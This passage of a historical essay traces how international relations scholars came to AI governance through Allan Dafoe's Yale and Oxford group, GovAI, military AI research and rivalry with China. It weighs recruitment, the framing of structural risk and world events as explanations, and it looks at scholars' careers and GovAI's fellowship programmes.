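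The medium case depends most on politics. Companies might already have good reason to build safe systems, as bridge builders do. If not, lawsuits, regulation and angry customers might give them one after a few accidents. Or they might want profit and power too much to be patient. Dafoe thought this last outcome was most likely if careless development caused no recoverable accidents that could serve as a warning.

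#### Four sources of catastrophe

Dafoe listed four ways in which advanced AI could lead to catastrophe:

- Totalitarian governments could become very hard to remove. Lie detection and surveillance would help them find opponents, and autonomous weapons would not refuse to fire on a crowd, as soldiers sometimes have.
- Great powers could go to war. AI might reward a first strike, shift power quickly enough to tempt a declining state into a preventive war, or speed up a crisis beyond what leaders can manage.
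- Someone could build a system more capable than humans whose goals do not match human values. Dafoe thought this much more likely if laboratories and countries were racing, because safety work takes time.
- Competition could cause value erosion, the loss of other things people value, which Dafoe took up again in his 2020 essay.

Only the third source is an accident risk in the usual sense, and Dafoe tied even that one to racing. He described all four as negative externalities, meaning harms to people other than those who cause them. Economists usually prescribe institutions, such as a tax on pollution, to deal with externalities. Dafoe thought the harms from AI would be much harder to control because they could be extreme and would cross borders and generations. He argued that without the right institutions, anything less than "a technical miracle" might not be enough.

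#### Questions about international security

Dafoe thought the way AI interacts with international security might be the most important part of AI politics. Most basic AI research was public in 2018, and he asked when a government might start treating it as a matter of national security, what legal powers the government could use to close the research, and how companies might respond.

He also asked about technology races, which he defined by their large gains from being ahead. These gains tempt competitors to give up safety, transparency or democracy for speed. He thought it plausible that a race becomes more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks, but he asked whether this is generally true and cited an economic model in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart. The answer affects policy because, if close races are the dangerous ones, there is a case for leading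 developers to keep their methods secret so that rivals cannot catch up, though this would sacrifice some of the openness that scientists value.

He also asked what could start a race, using Sputnik as his example. American intelligence agencies knew about Soviet progress before the satellite went up in 1957, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade the public that the launch mattered little. Within months the United States had reorganised its technology policy anyway and created the agency now called DARPA. A government might therefore be pushed into a race that its own experts thought unnecessary. The rest of the security section covers how to avoid or end races, including the conditions under which states might cooperate.

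Dafoe thanked about forty people for comments, conversations or related work. Three were established IR scholars. Kenneth Schultz had worked on the domestic politics of arms control, Duncan Snidal on how states design international institutions, and Robert Trager on diplomacy. Most of the others worked on AI or existential risk, including Bostrom, Dario Amodei, Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The acknowledgments show that IR scholars were in contact with the group at least six months before the Lawfare essay appeared, but not that anyone changed fields.

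Near the end, Dafoe wrote that political scientists and political economists already study how to build institutions that govern well, and that people in AI governance should therefore learn from them and recruit them. The passage is about voting rules, constitutions and the division of power, so he had in mind scholars of domestic politics and political theory at least as much as scholars of war.

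### Zwetsloot's syllabus

In May 2018 Remco Zwetsloot ran a two-week research bootcamp at Yale on arms control and arms races. Two months later he turned the material into a reading list, *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (Zwetsloot 2018). He wrote it for people new to both fields, AI people who wanted an IR angle, and IR people who wanted to work on AI. The IR people would already know much of the theory and could skip or skim it.

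The list starts with AI and national strategies. It then covers the ideas IR scholars use most: bargaining, verification and enforcement, signalling, deterrence, the offense-defense balance, and norms and institutions. This part includes work by Fearon, Powell and Jervis, some of whose theories of war and the security dilemma were decades old. Zwetsloot noted that almost none of these readings mention AI, but he thought they were highly relevant, at least for anyone who believed that avoiding catastrophe would take international cooperation. The last part applies the ideas to arms control, races and earlier technologies.

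He also pointed out one way the older theory of arms races might not fit AI. In the usual account, weapons make a state more secure but use up money it would rather spend on something else. Investment in AI can also earn money, so a state might become richer as it raced. A theory that relies on the cost of arming to restrain states could then underestimate how long they would keep racing. This objection is hard to spot without knowing the arms-race literature, which suggests IR scholars had more to offer than terminology.

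Zwetsloot included preventive attack, in which a state strikes to stop a rival from acquiring a technology, among the rarer dangers. He thought this was probably a distant risk for AI. The case he suggested was the American debate from 1960 to 1964 about whether to attack China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb.

The syllabus is better evidence of deliberate recruitment than the Boston talk, because in it Zwetsloot addressed IR scholars directly, seven months before he and Dafoe published the Lawfare essay. But he appealed to them through topics they already taught, so his recruiting is hard to separate from a framing. He warned that research on AI races was thin and little thinking had been done on AI and arms control.

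### The structural argument before it had a name

The obvious objection to the recruitment explanation is that the structural argument came before the Lawfare essay. In 2017 Dafoe was already arguing that safety depends on whether competition leaves developers time to test. In his 2018 agenda he traced catastrophe to rivalry and weak institutions. The Lawfare essay mainly added a name and a clearer contrast with accidents and misuse. If the argument rather than the label attracted people, the dates no longer show that recruitment came before the framing.

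Funders were using similar ideas too. In a 2017 talk, Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, separated misalignment risks from strategic risks, which come from how influential actors react to advanced AI. Dafoe thanked Dewey in a footnote to the agenda for suggesting how to state the risks. Since Dewey both oversaw grants to Dafoe and helped him word the problem, it is hard to say whether the money or the argument came first.

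Dafoe also took the argument to security scholars in person, in a January 2018 talk at CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security. The abstract in CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018) includes an early version of the three clusters and a warning about an international arms race. He told the audience that the work had to draw on "the full body of social science and policy expertise". Those present could have heard the structural argument a year before it was named.

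In the 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, he advised students who wanted to study advanced AI to present it as a case of something political scientists already worked on, such as the governance of emerging technologies or past attempts at international cooperation. He had been impressed by how many professors at Oxford and Yale would supervise a student who framed the topic well. This is direct evidence that framing helped recruitment, at least in the recruiter's judgement. But he meant fitting AI into established topics, which is broader than structural risk and would have worked for a student who had never heard of that concept.

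Few people outside the group could have read the argument at length. In their conversation, Anderljung and Garfinkel say that many researchers had moved away from the picture of risk in *Superintelligence* without publishing their new reasons. Garfinkel gave structural risks as one example of an idea without a longer write-up, and said Dafoe was thinking about them a great deal. Garfinkel had begun his doctorate at Oxford by then, so the Lawfare essay, which is short, had probably already been published. Scholars elsewhere were more likely to find the full argument in a talk, a shared draft or a visit than in a journal.

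The dates therefore rule out the simplest version of the framing explanation, in which the 2019 essay brought in the first IR scholars. Dafoe and his colleagues could still have persuaded people with the same argument from 2017 onwards. Between 2017 and 2019, people often heard the argument as they were being recruited.

### From Oxford centre to independent think tank

In 2021 DeepMind offered Dafoe a senior role, but Oxford would not let him hold both posts. GovAI explained that its status as a university centre depended on his appointment, so it became an independent nonprofit. It had already considered the move, partly because a nonprofit would have less administrative work and partly because most of its members were based elsewhere. The move also gave it more freedom to hire and raise money. By contrast, the Future of Humanity Institute said in its closing statement that its Oxford faculty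 had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020. The institute closed in April 2024.

One reader of the announcement objected that a body co-led by a DeepMind employee would have a severe conflict of interest over the regulation of AI companies. A member of GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict would stay out of the relevant decisions, and that GovAI wanted a board without a majority from industry, policy or academia. Dafoe became president, an advisory role, and Garfinkel took over as acting director. GovAI's relaunch notice listed two of the IR scholars who had visited in 2019 in senior posts, Trager as head of strategic modelling and Barnhart as head of applied research.

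GovAI raised $3.8 million that year. Its list of publications for 2021 opens with seven works under the heading of political science and international relations. Some are about AI and others are conventional IR research, such as a study of how states build reputations for resolve. The group was evidently willing to support IR scholars in work they might have done anyway, which would have made joining it less risky.

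GovAI has since become a think tank with offices in Washington and London. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes its founding premise, that AI would probably transform the world, as speculative at the time. GovAI now lists eight areas of work: assessing threats, managing risk in AI companies, the economics of AI, regulation of the most advanced systems, geopolitics and military applications, adoption by armies and government agencies, technical tools for governance, and research on future capabilities. The geopolitics area covers competition between the United States and China and the forms of international cooperation that might work. Most of the other areas need economists, lawyers or engineers at least as much as scholars of war.

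## The view that military AI and rivalry with China brought security scholars in anyway

Paul Scharre had worked on autonomous weapons for about ten years when he published a book on them in 2018. He started as a policy analyst at the Pentagon, years before Dafoe set up his group at Yale, and helped create the American military's guidelines on such weapons. He did not need a theory of AI risk to become interested in AI. According to the third explanation, other security scholars were in much the same position, because they already studied weapons, armies and great powers, and AI was becoming important to all three.

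### Autonomous weapons and the Pentagon

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one. In 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which called for a ban. A year later governments began to discuss the weapons at the United Nations in Geneva. By February 2015 Scharre and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, had written an introduction to the subject for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

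In his review *Army of None*, Klare (2018) wrote that Scharre's book was about the military, political, moral and legal consequences of letting machines choose and destroy targets. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, *Army of None* (2018), Scharre explained why armed forces might allow this even if they would rather keep people in control. People steered most drones remotely, and an enemy could jam the link, as Russia was doing to American drones in Syria. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance what a drone should do when it loses contact. It could fly home, take photographs, or attack targets a person had already chosen. The hard case is a target nobody knew about beforehand, such as a mobile North Korean missile launcher. Missiles can also arrive faster than people can respond, so at least 30 countries had defensive systems with a fully automatic mode.

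Scharre also asked why autonomous weapons were still rare when the technology was decades old. In the 1980s the US Navy had a missile that could search for Soviet ships on its own, but withdrew it in the 1990s. People familiar with the missile told him it made little sense to fire something so expensive without knowing where the ships were, since it would not come back. A drone that finds nothing can return, so this objection no longer holds.

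The Pentagon's interest in AI grew over the same years. As deputy defense secretary, Robert Work led the Third Offset, an attempt to preserve American military superiority with new technologies. Project Maven, which Google joined, aimed to automate the analysis of drone video. Security scholars could follow this through speeches, budgets and weapons programmes, their usual material.

### Horowitz on which armies would benefit

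In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) asked how AI would change the relative strength of states. He considered only narrow AI, meaning systems that do one constrained task, and treated AI as a general purpose technology rather than a weapon.

Horowitz relied on a theory from his 2010 book about the spread of military innovations. It predicts that an innovation spreads more slowly if it is expensive, or if armed forces have to reorganise to use it. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was committed to battleships and used carriers mainly to launch planes that spotted targets for them. The American and Japanese navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield and transformed naval war. Horowitz thought the United States might repeat Britain's mistake with AI. Project Maven was fairly easy to adopt because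 it threatened nobody's status, whereas an air force run by fighter pilots might resist large swarms of cheap drones.

Horowitz considered two ways in which military AI could spread. If it depends mostly on commercial technology, it will spread quickly, and a country that gets ahead will soon lose its lead. Many countries would then compete, as they did over steel and chemicals in the late 19th century, and armies with equally good machines might try to win by having more of them. But the most useful military AI may be something with no civilian counterpart, perhaps software that coordinates a whole battle. Rivals would find such AI harder to copy, and a few great powers could gain a more lasting advantage.

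Horowitz knew the work on existential risk, and his notes cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and some of Dafoe's slides. He left general AI out of the article because experts disagreed about when it would arrive, and he doubted that one country could get far enough ahead to lock in its advantage before others caught up.

He also said there had been little systematic academic work on AI and national security. This is some evidence against the third explanation, as is the complaint Zwetsloot and Dafoe made about social scientists nine months later.

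### RAND on nuclear war

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, came to AI through the study of nuclear weapons. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports on three workshops of nuclear-security specialists and AI researchers held in May and June 2017. RAND paid for the project from donations and its own income. The workshops took place shortly before China released its national AI plan, so the plan cannot have prompted them.

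Geist and Lohn begin instead with Status-6, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that appeared on a slide shown on Russian television in November 2015. The drone would steer itself around American defences and carry a thermonuclear warhead to the coast. They interpret it as a sign that Russia feared for the survival of its other nuclear forces. Geist had trained as a historian and Lohn as an engineer, so their study is better evidence of what interested security institutions than of why political scientists took up AI.

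Geist and Lohn's most detailed case is the mobile missile launcher. Russia and China rely heavily on these launchers because they are hard to find. AI could help find them, but a launcher can move while a weapon is on its way. RAND's model estimated that covering one launcher would take three 475-kiloton warheads with a flight time of ten minutes, or five 100-kiloton warheads. One or two nuclear cruise missiles would be enough if fired from close by. An attacker would therefore need weapons near the launchers as well as good AI. Geist and Lohn suggested that states could agree not to base weapons there.

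Like Kilian, they thought an ability to find an enemy's weapons could upset deterrence even if it was only suspected. A system that almost worked could be worse than a working one, because it would leave both sides uncertain.

The participants disagreed about whether AI could track launchers. At the second workshop, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that it could. Another group, which included an expert on neural networks that produce realistic fakes, thought states would be able to fool such a system. Being able to do so might reassure a state that its launchers would survive, but a state that thought it could fool an enemy's warning system might be more willing to attack.

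*Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, examined these questions in more depth and proposed technical, organisational and policy measures to reduce the risk.

### China's plan and Ding's index

China's State Council released its national AI plan on 20 July 2017. The plan calls AI "a new focus of international competition" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017) and seeks a first-mover advantage for China. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The State Council also wanted civilian and military researchers to share resources and results.

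Foreign analysts reacted quickly to China's plan, and The Diplomat's *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017) appeared before the end of the month. In September Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In November Work and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, urged the American government to respond to China's plan with one of its own. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with Schmidt as chair and Work as vice chair.

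Jeffrey Ding (2018) wrote about the plan in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* while at Dafoe's centre in Oxford. He thanked Dafoe and Garfinkel for their comments. He also thanked Elsa Kania, who had helped translate the plan, and drew on her CNAS study of the Chinese military.

Ding set out to correct four beliefs: that China's AI planning began with the 2017 plan, that the central government controlled everything, that China was winning an AI arms race, and that nobody in China discussed AI safety. On the first, he pointed out that the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan. He also reported that two professors who advised on the plan called AlphaGo's 2016 victory a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials. AlphaGo had also prompted Dafoe to contact Bostrom, so it helped start both the Oxford group and the Chinese policy that alarmed Washington.

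To test the claim that China was winning, Ding built an index of national AI potential. He estimated each country's share of the world total for four drivers of AI development, averaging where he had more than one measure of a driver. The index is the average of the four shares.

| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor market share; funding for makers of one type of AI chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
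| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | AI experts; presentations at a leading conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Commercial sector | AI companies; two measures of investment | 25.9 | 41.1 |
| Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

China scored about half as much as the United States and led only in data. Some people in the industry thought data mattered most, so Ding calculated how much more weight it would need for the two countries to tie. If data counts *w* times as much as each of the other drivers, the scores are equal when 20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6, so *w* is about 5.2. Ding gave the figure more cautiously, as over four times.

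The number of phone users is a crude measure of data, and Ding called the index a first attempt. The index was still useful in a debate that had often relied on impressions.

Ding was also cautious about military AI. Some Chinese officers expected it to revolutionise war, but he found much of the Chinese academic literature abstract and speculative. He thought economic growth was the main reason for China's interest in AI. On safety, he noted that only three of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed an open letter against autonomous weapons worked at Chinese institutions. He also described a 2017 book, co-written by researchers at the technology company Tencent, that called for strong regulation of AI.

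In the same discussion of military AI, Ding used both Bostrom's phrase "decisive strategic advantage" and Kania's research on the Chinese army. He had colleagues and a place to publish at the Oxford centre, but his subject and much of his audience came from the rivalry with China. According to GovAI, the report led to an invitation to lecture to policymakers in Washington. Two of his Oxford colleagues, Jade Leung and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, published an article on the Pentagon's new AI centre the same year. The effects of recruitment and world events are therefore hard to separate in the group's own work.

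### Different questions about AI

In his 2018 agenda, Dafoe asked what a leading laboratory and governments should do if the laboratory expected to build, within 6 to 24 months, systems better than humans at tasks such as persuasion, hacking and military strategy. The military scholars usually started from a government or an army with a fallible machine. Scharre asked what a drone should do when it loses contact with its operator, and Horowitz asked whether armed forces would promote soldiers who understood algorithms. Geist and Lohn were concerned with crisis stability, which is high when leaders in a confrontation feel little pressure to escalate.

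The difference is clearest in how they treated superintelligence. Geist and Lohn gave it little space, reasoning that it would either save or destroy humanity and that nuclear strategy would hardly matter in either case. Someone worried about extinction would consider this a reason to study superintelligence first. The two sets of questions overlapped, since great-power war was one of Dafoe's four sources of catastrophe. Scharre's book also has a chapter on "the rise of intelligent machines", according to the contents list in the blog post *Paul Scharre* (2023).

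The overlap has grown since then. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) comes from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania institute that Horowitz now directs. Its contributors consider whether the main danger lies in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) or in the uncertain period before anyone reaches it. They also ask whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities in more hands. Horowitz had left general AI out of his 2018 article, so this is a considerable change for his field. Scholars also still study the older questions. In the Texas National Security Review podcast *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), the journal's editors interviewed him about his new article on AI and strategic stability, part of a special issue.

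The third explanation can account for this change too. By 2025, companies and governments were openly competing to build AGI, so security scholars had a reason to study it whether or not they had read anything about structural risk.

### Structural arguments under other names

A defender of the framing explanation can reply that these scholars were describing structural risks without using the term. Horowitz expected AI to create security dilemmas whether it spread quickly or slowly. If it spreads slowly, states will fear that a rival could gain a lasting lead. If it spreads quickly, they will feel they have to race to keep up. States can watch a rival build an aircraft carrier, but progress in AI is hard to measure, so they will tend to assume the worst. He cited Jervis's 1978 article for this argument.

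Scharre's automatic defences are another example, because the speed of one side's missiles pushes the other to take people out of the decision. Geist and Lohn described how mistrust can have a similar effect. If the United States developed a way to find a small nuclear power's launchers, Russia and China would worry that it could later find theirs, whatever the Americans intended. Geist and Lohn also warned that governments might feel pressure to use AI before it was reliable.

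The reply is right about these mechanisms, but it fits other parts of the same works less well. Whether an autonomous weapon can obey the laws of war is a legal question, and an enemy who corrupts the training data of a nuclear advice system is misusing AI. Horowitz's account of why some armies adopt inventions badly is mostly about their internal organisation.

The reply is also a weak explanation of what brought the scholars in. Horowitz could take the security dilemma from his own field without help from anyone who wrote about AI risk. Writers on AI risk also seem to have taken ideas from security studies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe credited other analysts with their leading example, in which AI exposes a state's nuclear forces, and Geist and Lohn had published a detailed study of that problem the year before.

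AI plausibly attracted security scholars because it looked like a contest between states, which is a looser version of the framing explanation. But Putin, Schmidt and China's State Council were all describing AI that way in 2017, and they were mainly concerned with winning.

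## What scholars' careers show about why they came and where they went

Dafoe contacted Bostrom after AlphaGo's success, while Horowitz came to AI from research on how armies adopt inventions. The careers of other early arrivals help show how typical these two routes were. The table lists nine scholars by the date of their first known involvement with AI. GovAI's *Team* page is the source for seven of the current posts, and The Org's directory entry *Remco Zwetsloot* is the source for Zwetsloot's.

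| Scholar | First known involvement | Background and route | Current post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Horowitz | By 2015 | Political scientist who studied military innovation; wrote about autonomous weapons with Scharre | Director of Perry World House, University of Pennsylvania |
| Allan Dafoe | 2016 | IR scholar; contacted Bostrom after AlphaGo's success | Senior director of frontier strategy and governance, Google DeepMind |
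| Ben Garfinkel | 2016 | Studied physics and philosophy; came through effective altruism and began an IR doctorate later | Executive director of GovAI |
| Jeffrey Ding | 2018 | Wrote about China's AI plan at Dafoe's Oxford centre | Assistant professor of political science, George Washington University |
| Remco Zwetsloot | 2018 | Graduate student in political science; ran a bootcamp on arms races at Yale | Executive director of the Horizon Institute for Public Service |
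| Jade Leung | 2018 | Helped to found and lead GovAI | Chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute and AI adviser to the prime minister |
| Baobao Zhang | By 2018 | Political scientist; worked with Dafoe on surveys | Associate professor of political science, Syracuse University |
| Robert Trager | By 2018 | IR scholar who studied diplomacy; in contact with Dafoe, then a visitor to his group | International governance lead at GovAI |
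| Joslyn Barnhart | 2019 | Political scientist; visited GovAI | Senior research scientist, Google DeepMind |

Eight of the nine were involved before the Lawfare essay appeared in February 2019. Barnhart visited GovAI that same year. Sophie-Charlotte Fischer also started before the essay, writing about the Pentagon's AI centre with Leung in 2018. Matthijs Maas published an article on governing military AI in 2019, which Bode cites in *AI Technologies and International Relations*, a review of the field. Academic articles usually take months to reach print, so Maas had probably started before the essay too.

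These dates are weaker evidence than they look, because most of the people in the table were early GovAI staff or visitors, and early dates are bound to be common among them. The table would not include a doctoral student elsewhere who read the Lawfare essay in 2020 and changed thesis topic. It therefore provides little evidence about the people who came after the founders.

Dafoe and Garfinkel have given the fullest accounts of their own motives, and neither credits a new way of describing the risk. The others' motives have to be inferred from their first links to AI. Zhang, Trager and Barnhart are first linked to it through Dafoe's group, which suggests recruitment. In slides for a talk, Dafoe (2019) listed Zhang as one of five people working on expert surveys, alongside AI researchers such as Katja Grace. Ding's and Fischer's careers are consistent with both recruitment and a response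 to world events. Horowitz is the clearest case of a scholar who came to AI through his usual subject.

Like Garfinkel, Zwetsloot turned to AI before he had finished training as a scholar. Lawfare's *Remco Zwetsloot* lists him as a doctoral student in political science at Yale. When he later joined CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, he was completing a doctorate in IR at Oxford. He had worked at OpenAI in 2018. Whatever first interested these scholars, the young ones could act on it more easily, because a professor who changes subject may have to set aside years of work. Dafoe himself had planned to wait for tenure.

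### Evidence from the wider discipline

IR scholars' interest in AI grew after 2019, but they had studied it before then, and most of their work was about war. If the structural framing had brought them in generally, their work on AI should have been scarce before 2019 and should have dealt mainly with competition and weak institutions.

In *Charting AI IR*, Baele and Bukhari introduce a 2024 collection of short articles on AI in international relations (IR). They find that most research on AI in IR has concerned warfare, followed by international law and norms, and strategy. They trace the first attempts to the early 1990s. Much of the work they cite came out before February 2019, including a 2016 article by Ayoub and Payne on AI and strategy and a 2017 study by Allen and Chan of what might happen if one state gained a decisive advantage in AI-based analysis.

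They also cite Denise Garcia, who argued in 2015, four years before the Lawfare essay, that states needed global rules on military AI to prevent a new arms race. Her argument is structural and came out of the campaign to restrict autonomous weapons, so IR scholars did not need to hear the idea from people worried about superintelligence.

In the same collection, Christopher Whyte, Scott Cuomo and Benjamin Jensen describe a surge of interest in AI in the first three years of the 2020s. They compare it with the wave of work on cyber conflict that leading IR journals published in the 2010s. The comparison favours the third explanation, because it suggests that IR scholars regularly take up a new military technology once it becomes prominent.

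Bode found that research on AI in IR goes back further than expected. Its main themes are the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics, and much of it uses established IR concepts. This use of established concepts is weak evidence on whether the framing or the news drew scholars in. Scholars drawn by the framing would have applied familiar ideas to a problem they recognised, but those who came because of the news would also have started with the ideas they already had.

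*The Science of Quantitative Social Science in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that social science journals published fewer than 150 articles using AI terms in 2014 and more than 8,500 in 2025. Articles on political polarisation, another popular subject, reached about 2,300 in 2025. The AI counts cover all the social sciences, so AI research in IR may have grown faster or more slowly. Even so, it is hard to credit much of this growth to one short essay or one small research group.

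The American Political Science Association (APSA) came to the subject later. It says it created a task force on AI in autumn 2025. The task force's report, *Artificial Intelligence, Politics, and Political Science*, edited by Persily and Tucker (2026), has twelve chapters by close to 60 scholars, on topics including public opinion, elections, labour markets, regulation and the power of a few AI companies. Most of these topics concern politics within countries and the generative AI that the public now uses. Neither rivalry between states nor recruitment by existential-risk researchers seems necessary to explain why political scientists would study them.

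There is some overlap with the Oxford tradition, as Benjamin Harack of Oxford University organised an APSA workshop on AI, arms races and wars in April 2025. The announcement, Political Science Now's *International Politics of AI*, begins with AI's rapid progress and states' reassessment of its risks. It then raises the possibility that AI could reorder the world economy and military power, and so lead to arms races or great-power war. Scholars could have come to the workshop because of this argument, the news about AI, or both.

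Foreign policy specialists now commonly hold a view close to the structural one. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*, report that the experts agreed on almost nothing except that nobody was prepared to govern the AI that might be coming. But the Council on Foreign Relations asked them what they expected by 2035, not what first interested them in AI, so they may have come to the subject for another reason and adopted the structural argument afterwards.

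The evidence suggests that these scholars entered AI governance in two groups. A small group formed around Dafoe between 2016 and 2019, mostly through personal contact and recruitment. A much larger group came to the field through the issues of autonomous weapons, rivalry with China and, later, generative AI. The structural argument probably did more to shape what the first group studied than to bring its members together.

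### Companies, governments, universities and think tanks

Many of the early scholars no longer do conventional academic research. Dafoe and Barnhart are at DeepMind. Leung worked at OpenAI before she joined the British government, where she has a technical leadership post and advises the prime minister. Garfinkel and Trager work at GovAI, while Horowitz, Ding and Zhang have university posts.

People in GovAI's wider network hold a similar range of jobs. Its 2026 team page lists 26 affiliates and adjunct fellows, not all of them social scientists. Four work at Google DeepMind, and three are listed as professors. Others include the director of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, a fellow at the European Council on Foreign Relations and the chief executive of a forecasting company.

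Dafoe explained in the interview with 80,000 Hours why he moved to DeepMind. He had been informally advising two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, and thought he could advise them better if he understood the company's decisions from the inside. He also wanted to strengthen leaders whose character and concern for safety he admired. He had learned from history that a great deal depends, at pivotal moments, on who is present and what ideas they bring.

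This seems at odds with the structural argument, according to which most people in the same position would do much the same. If so, it should matter little whether Hassabis or someone else runs DeepMind. Dafoe could reply that individuals have more freedom in crises than in ordinary times, and that a company with a lead has more freedom than one struggling to keep up. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the structural argument less general, and someone who accepts the argument still has to judge when individuals matter.

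The work also moved away from IR. Dafoe's team at DeepMind tests models for dangerous capabilities, forecasts when such capabilities will arrive and advises on regulation. It also developed Google's framework for managing extreme risks from its most advanced models. A scholar of war can contribute to some of this, but much of it requires people who understand the models.

Zwetsloot went from studying arms races to studying the supply of skilled people. At Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), he worked on the American AI workforce, immigration, research security and the transfer of technology to China, according to CSET's *Remco Zwetsloot*. In 2022, three years after he and Dafoe complained about the shortage of social scientists, he co-founded and was running the Horizon Institute for Public Service. It tries to address a broader shortage by preparing people for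 policy work on AI, biotechnology and other new technologies.

The charity recommender Founders Pledge reports in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that every fellow who completed Horizon's fellowship stayed in policy or public service. But people who apply for such a fellowship usually want a policy career already. We cannot tell how much difference the programme made without knowing what similar applicants did after Horizon rejected them.

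### Why Dafoe valued people more than papers

Dafoe's 2020 essay explains why an organisation might put so much effort into careers. He imagines research having its effect in two stages. It first produces assets, such as technical solutions, insights, trusted advisers and a shared understanding of the risks. Later, a company head, general, diplomat or head of state makes an important decision, and the assets help that person make it well.

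Dafoe describes a "product model" of research, in which the main asset is the written answer to a research question. This suits a well-defined problem, such as developing a COVID-19 vaccine. He thought it badly undervalued research on AI governance, where he guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of the value came from other benefits, such as bringing in people with different expertise, making researchers more competent, giving them authority, expanding their networks, and helping to train and place junior colleagues. He calls this the "field-building model". He thought the written product mattered more in technical AI safety, but still accounted for less than half the value.

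Dafoe's reason was that nobody could write a useful plan many years in advance. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, and his work helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. But the attempt to establish it in 1945 and 1946 depended on things Wells could not have known, including disputes over Eastern Europe, espionage, details of how to produce the weapons, and the personalities of Truman and Stalin. Dafoe concluded that it would have been more useful to have experts ready who understood many subjects and had the trust of decision-makers.

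The example only partly supports him. Robert Oppenheimer and other brilliant people helped produce a serious plan for international control, which Dafoe thinks Bernard Baruch then distorted and argued for badly, and control still failed. The right experts may be necessary, but here they were far from enough.

The estimate has a large effect on hiring. Suppose a project is worth 100, with 20 coming from the paper and 80 from everything else. Doubling the value of the paper adds 20, and so does improving everything else by a quarter. A director who believes this should care a good deal about what researchers will do after the project ends. A junior scholar who will spend decades in the field may be a better choice than an eminent professor who would write a better paper and then return to their previous subject. The director should also want people from many disciplines, since nobody knows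 which expertise a future crisis will require.

Dafoe still thought papers mattered. Governments award research fellowships on the merits of the proposed research, even when they mainly want a better-trained population. He thought AI governance might also do best by emphasising good research, since people gain skill and authority by producing work that others respect.

The figure of 80 per cent is Dafoe's own estimate, and he offered no measurements for it. He noted that researchers have an incentive to exaggerate the value of their papers when they apply for grants. The head of a research centre has a similar incentive to value training and networks, which a centre provides. Dafoe also expected written products to matter more as governance problems became clearer and more urgent. This has happened in some areas. For 2026, GovAI planned to study how companies can comply with new AI laws in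 California, New York and the European Union, which calls for written answers. By Dafoe's own reasoning, 80 per cent is probably too high for such work now.

### GovAI's fellowships

GovAI has nonetheless expanded its training quickly. Its main programme is a three-month fellowship in which each participant does a supervised research project. In 2025 GovAI ran two rounds in London and its first in Washington. It counts 81 fellows for the year in one part of its annual report and 74 in another. It describes the larger figure as a 125 per cent increase, which implies about 36 in 2024. Applications rose from 9,700 to 18,000, or roughly 220 for each place.

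Fellows from the 2025 rounds went to the UK AI Security Institute, think tanks, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. About 60 per cent of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary roles or other fields, including technical AI safety. As with Horizon, some fellows would presumably have found jobs in AI governance anyway, especially as GovAI can choose from so many applicants.

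GovAI planned for around 100 fellows in 2026, with a larger Washington round in the summer. According to its website, more than 100 people now take part each year. It also hosted 15 research scholars on one-year visits in 2025 and aimed for 18 to 20 in 2026. Some staff go on loan to the British technology ministry or the OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy.

Political scientists are now only one of the groups that GovAI recruits. Its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* lists political science beside public policy, engineering, computer science, economics, biosecurity, cybersecurity, China studies and risk management, and requires no particular degree. Fellows receive $21,000 for the three months. GovAI also added a track to its 2026 London round for people who do not mainly want to do research. *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* describes operations and communications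 staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement professionals as among the most sought-after people in the field.

Some fellows move from one programme to another. One member of the 2026 fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) had built neural networks for brain-computer interfaces at NASA and then worked at the Foreign Office. He had just finished a GovAI fellowship, where he studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on advanced AI, according to IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. He is hard to classify as either a political scientist or an AI researcher who changed fields. As careers like his become more common, scholars who came to AI governance from IR make up a shrinking share of the people in it.

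### Do the programmes select people who already agree?

A programme that trains people for a field can also shape which opinions become common there. Dafoe wrote that most of the value of supporting research came from increasing the number of people who care about long-term AI governance and giving them skill, contacts and authority. GovAI asks applicants for its Washington fellowship to show serious interest in using their careers to help the world handle the transition to advanced AI. Someone who doubts that this transition will happen might not apply, or might not do well at interview.

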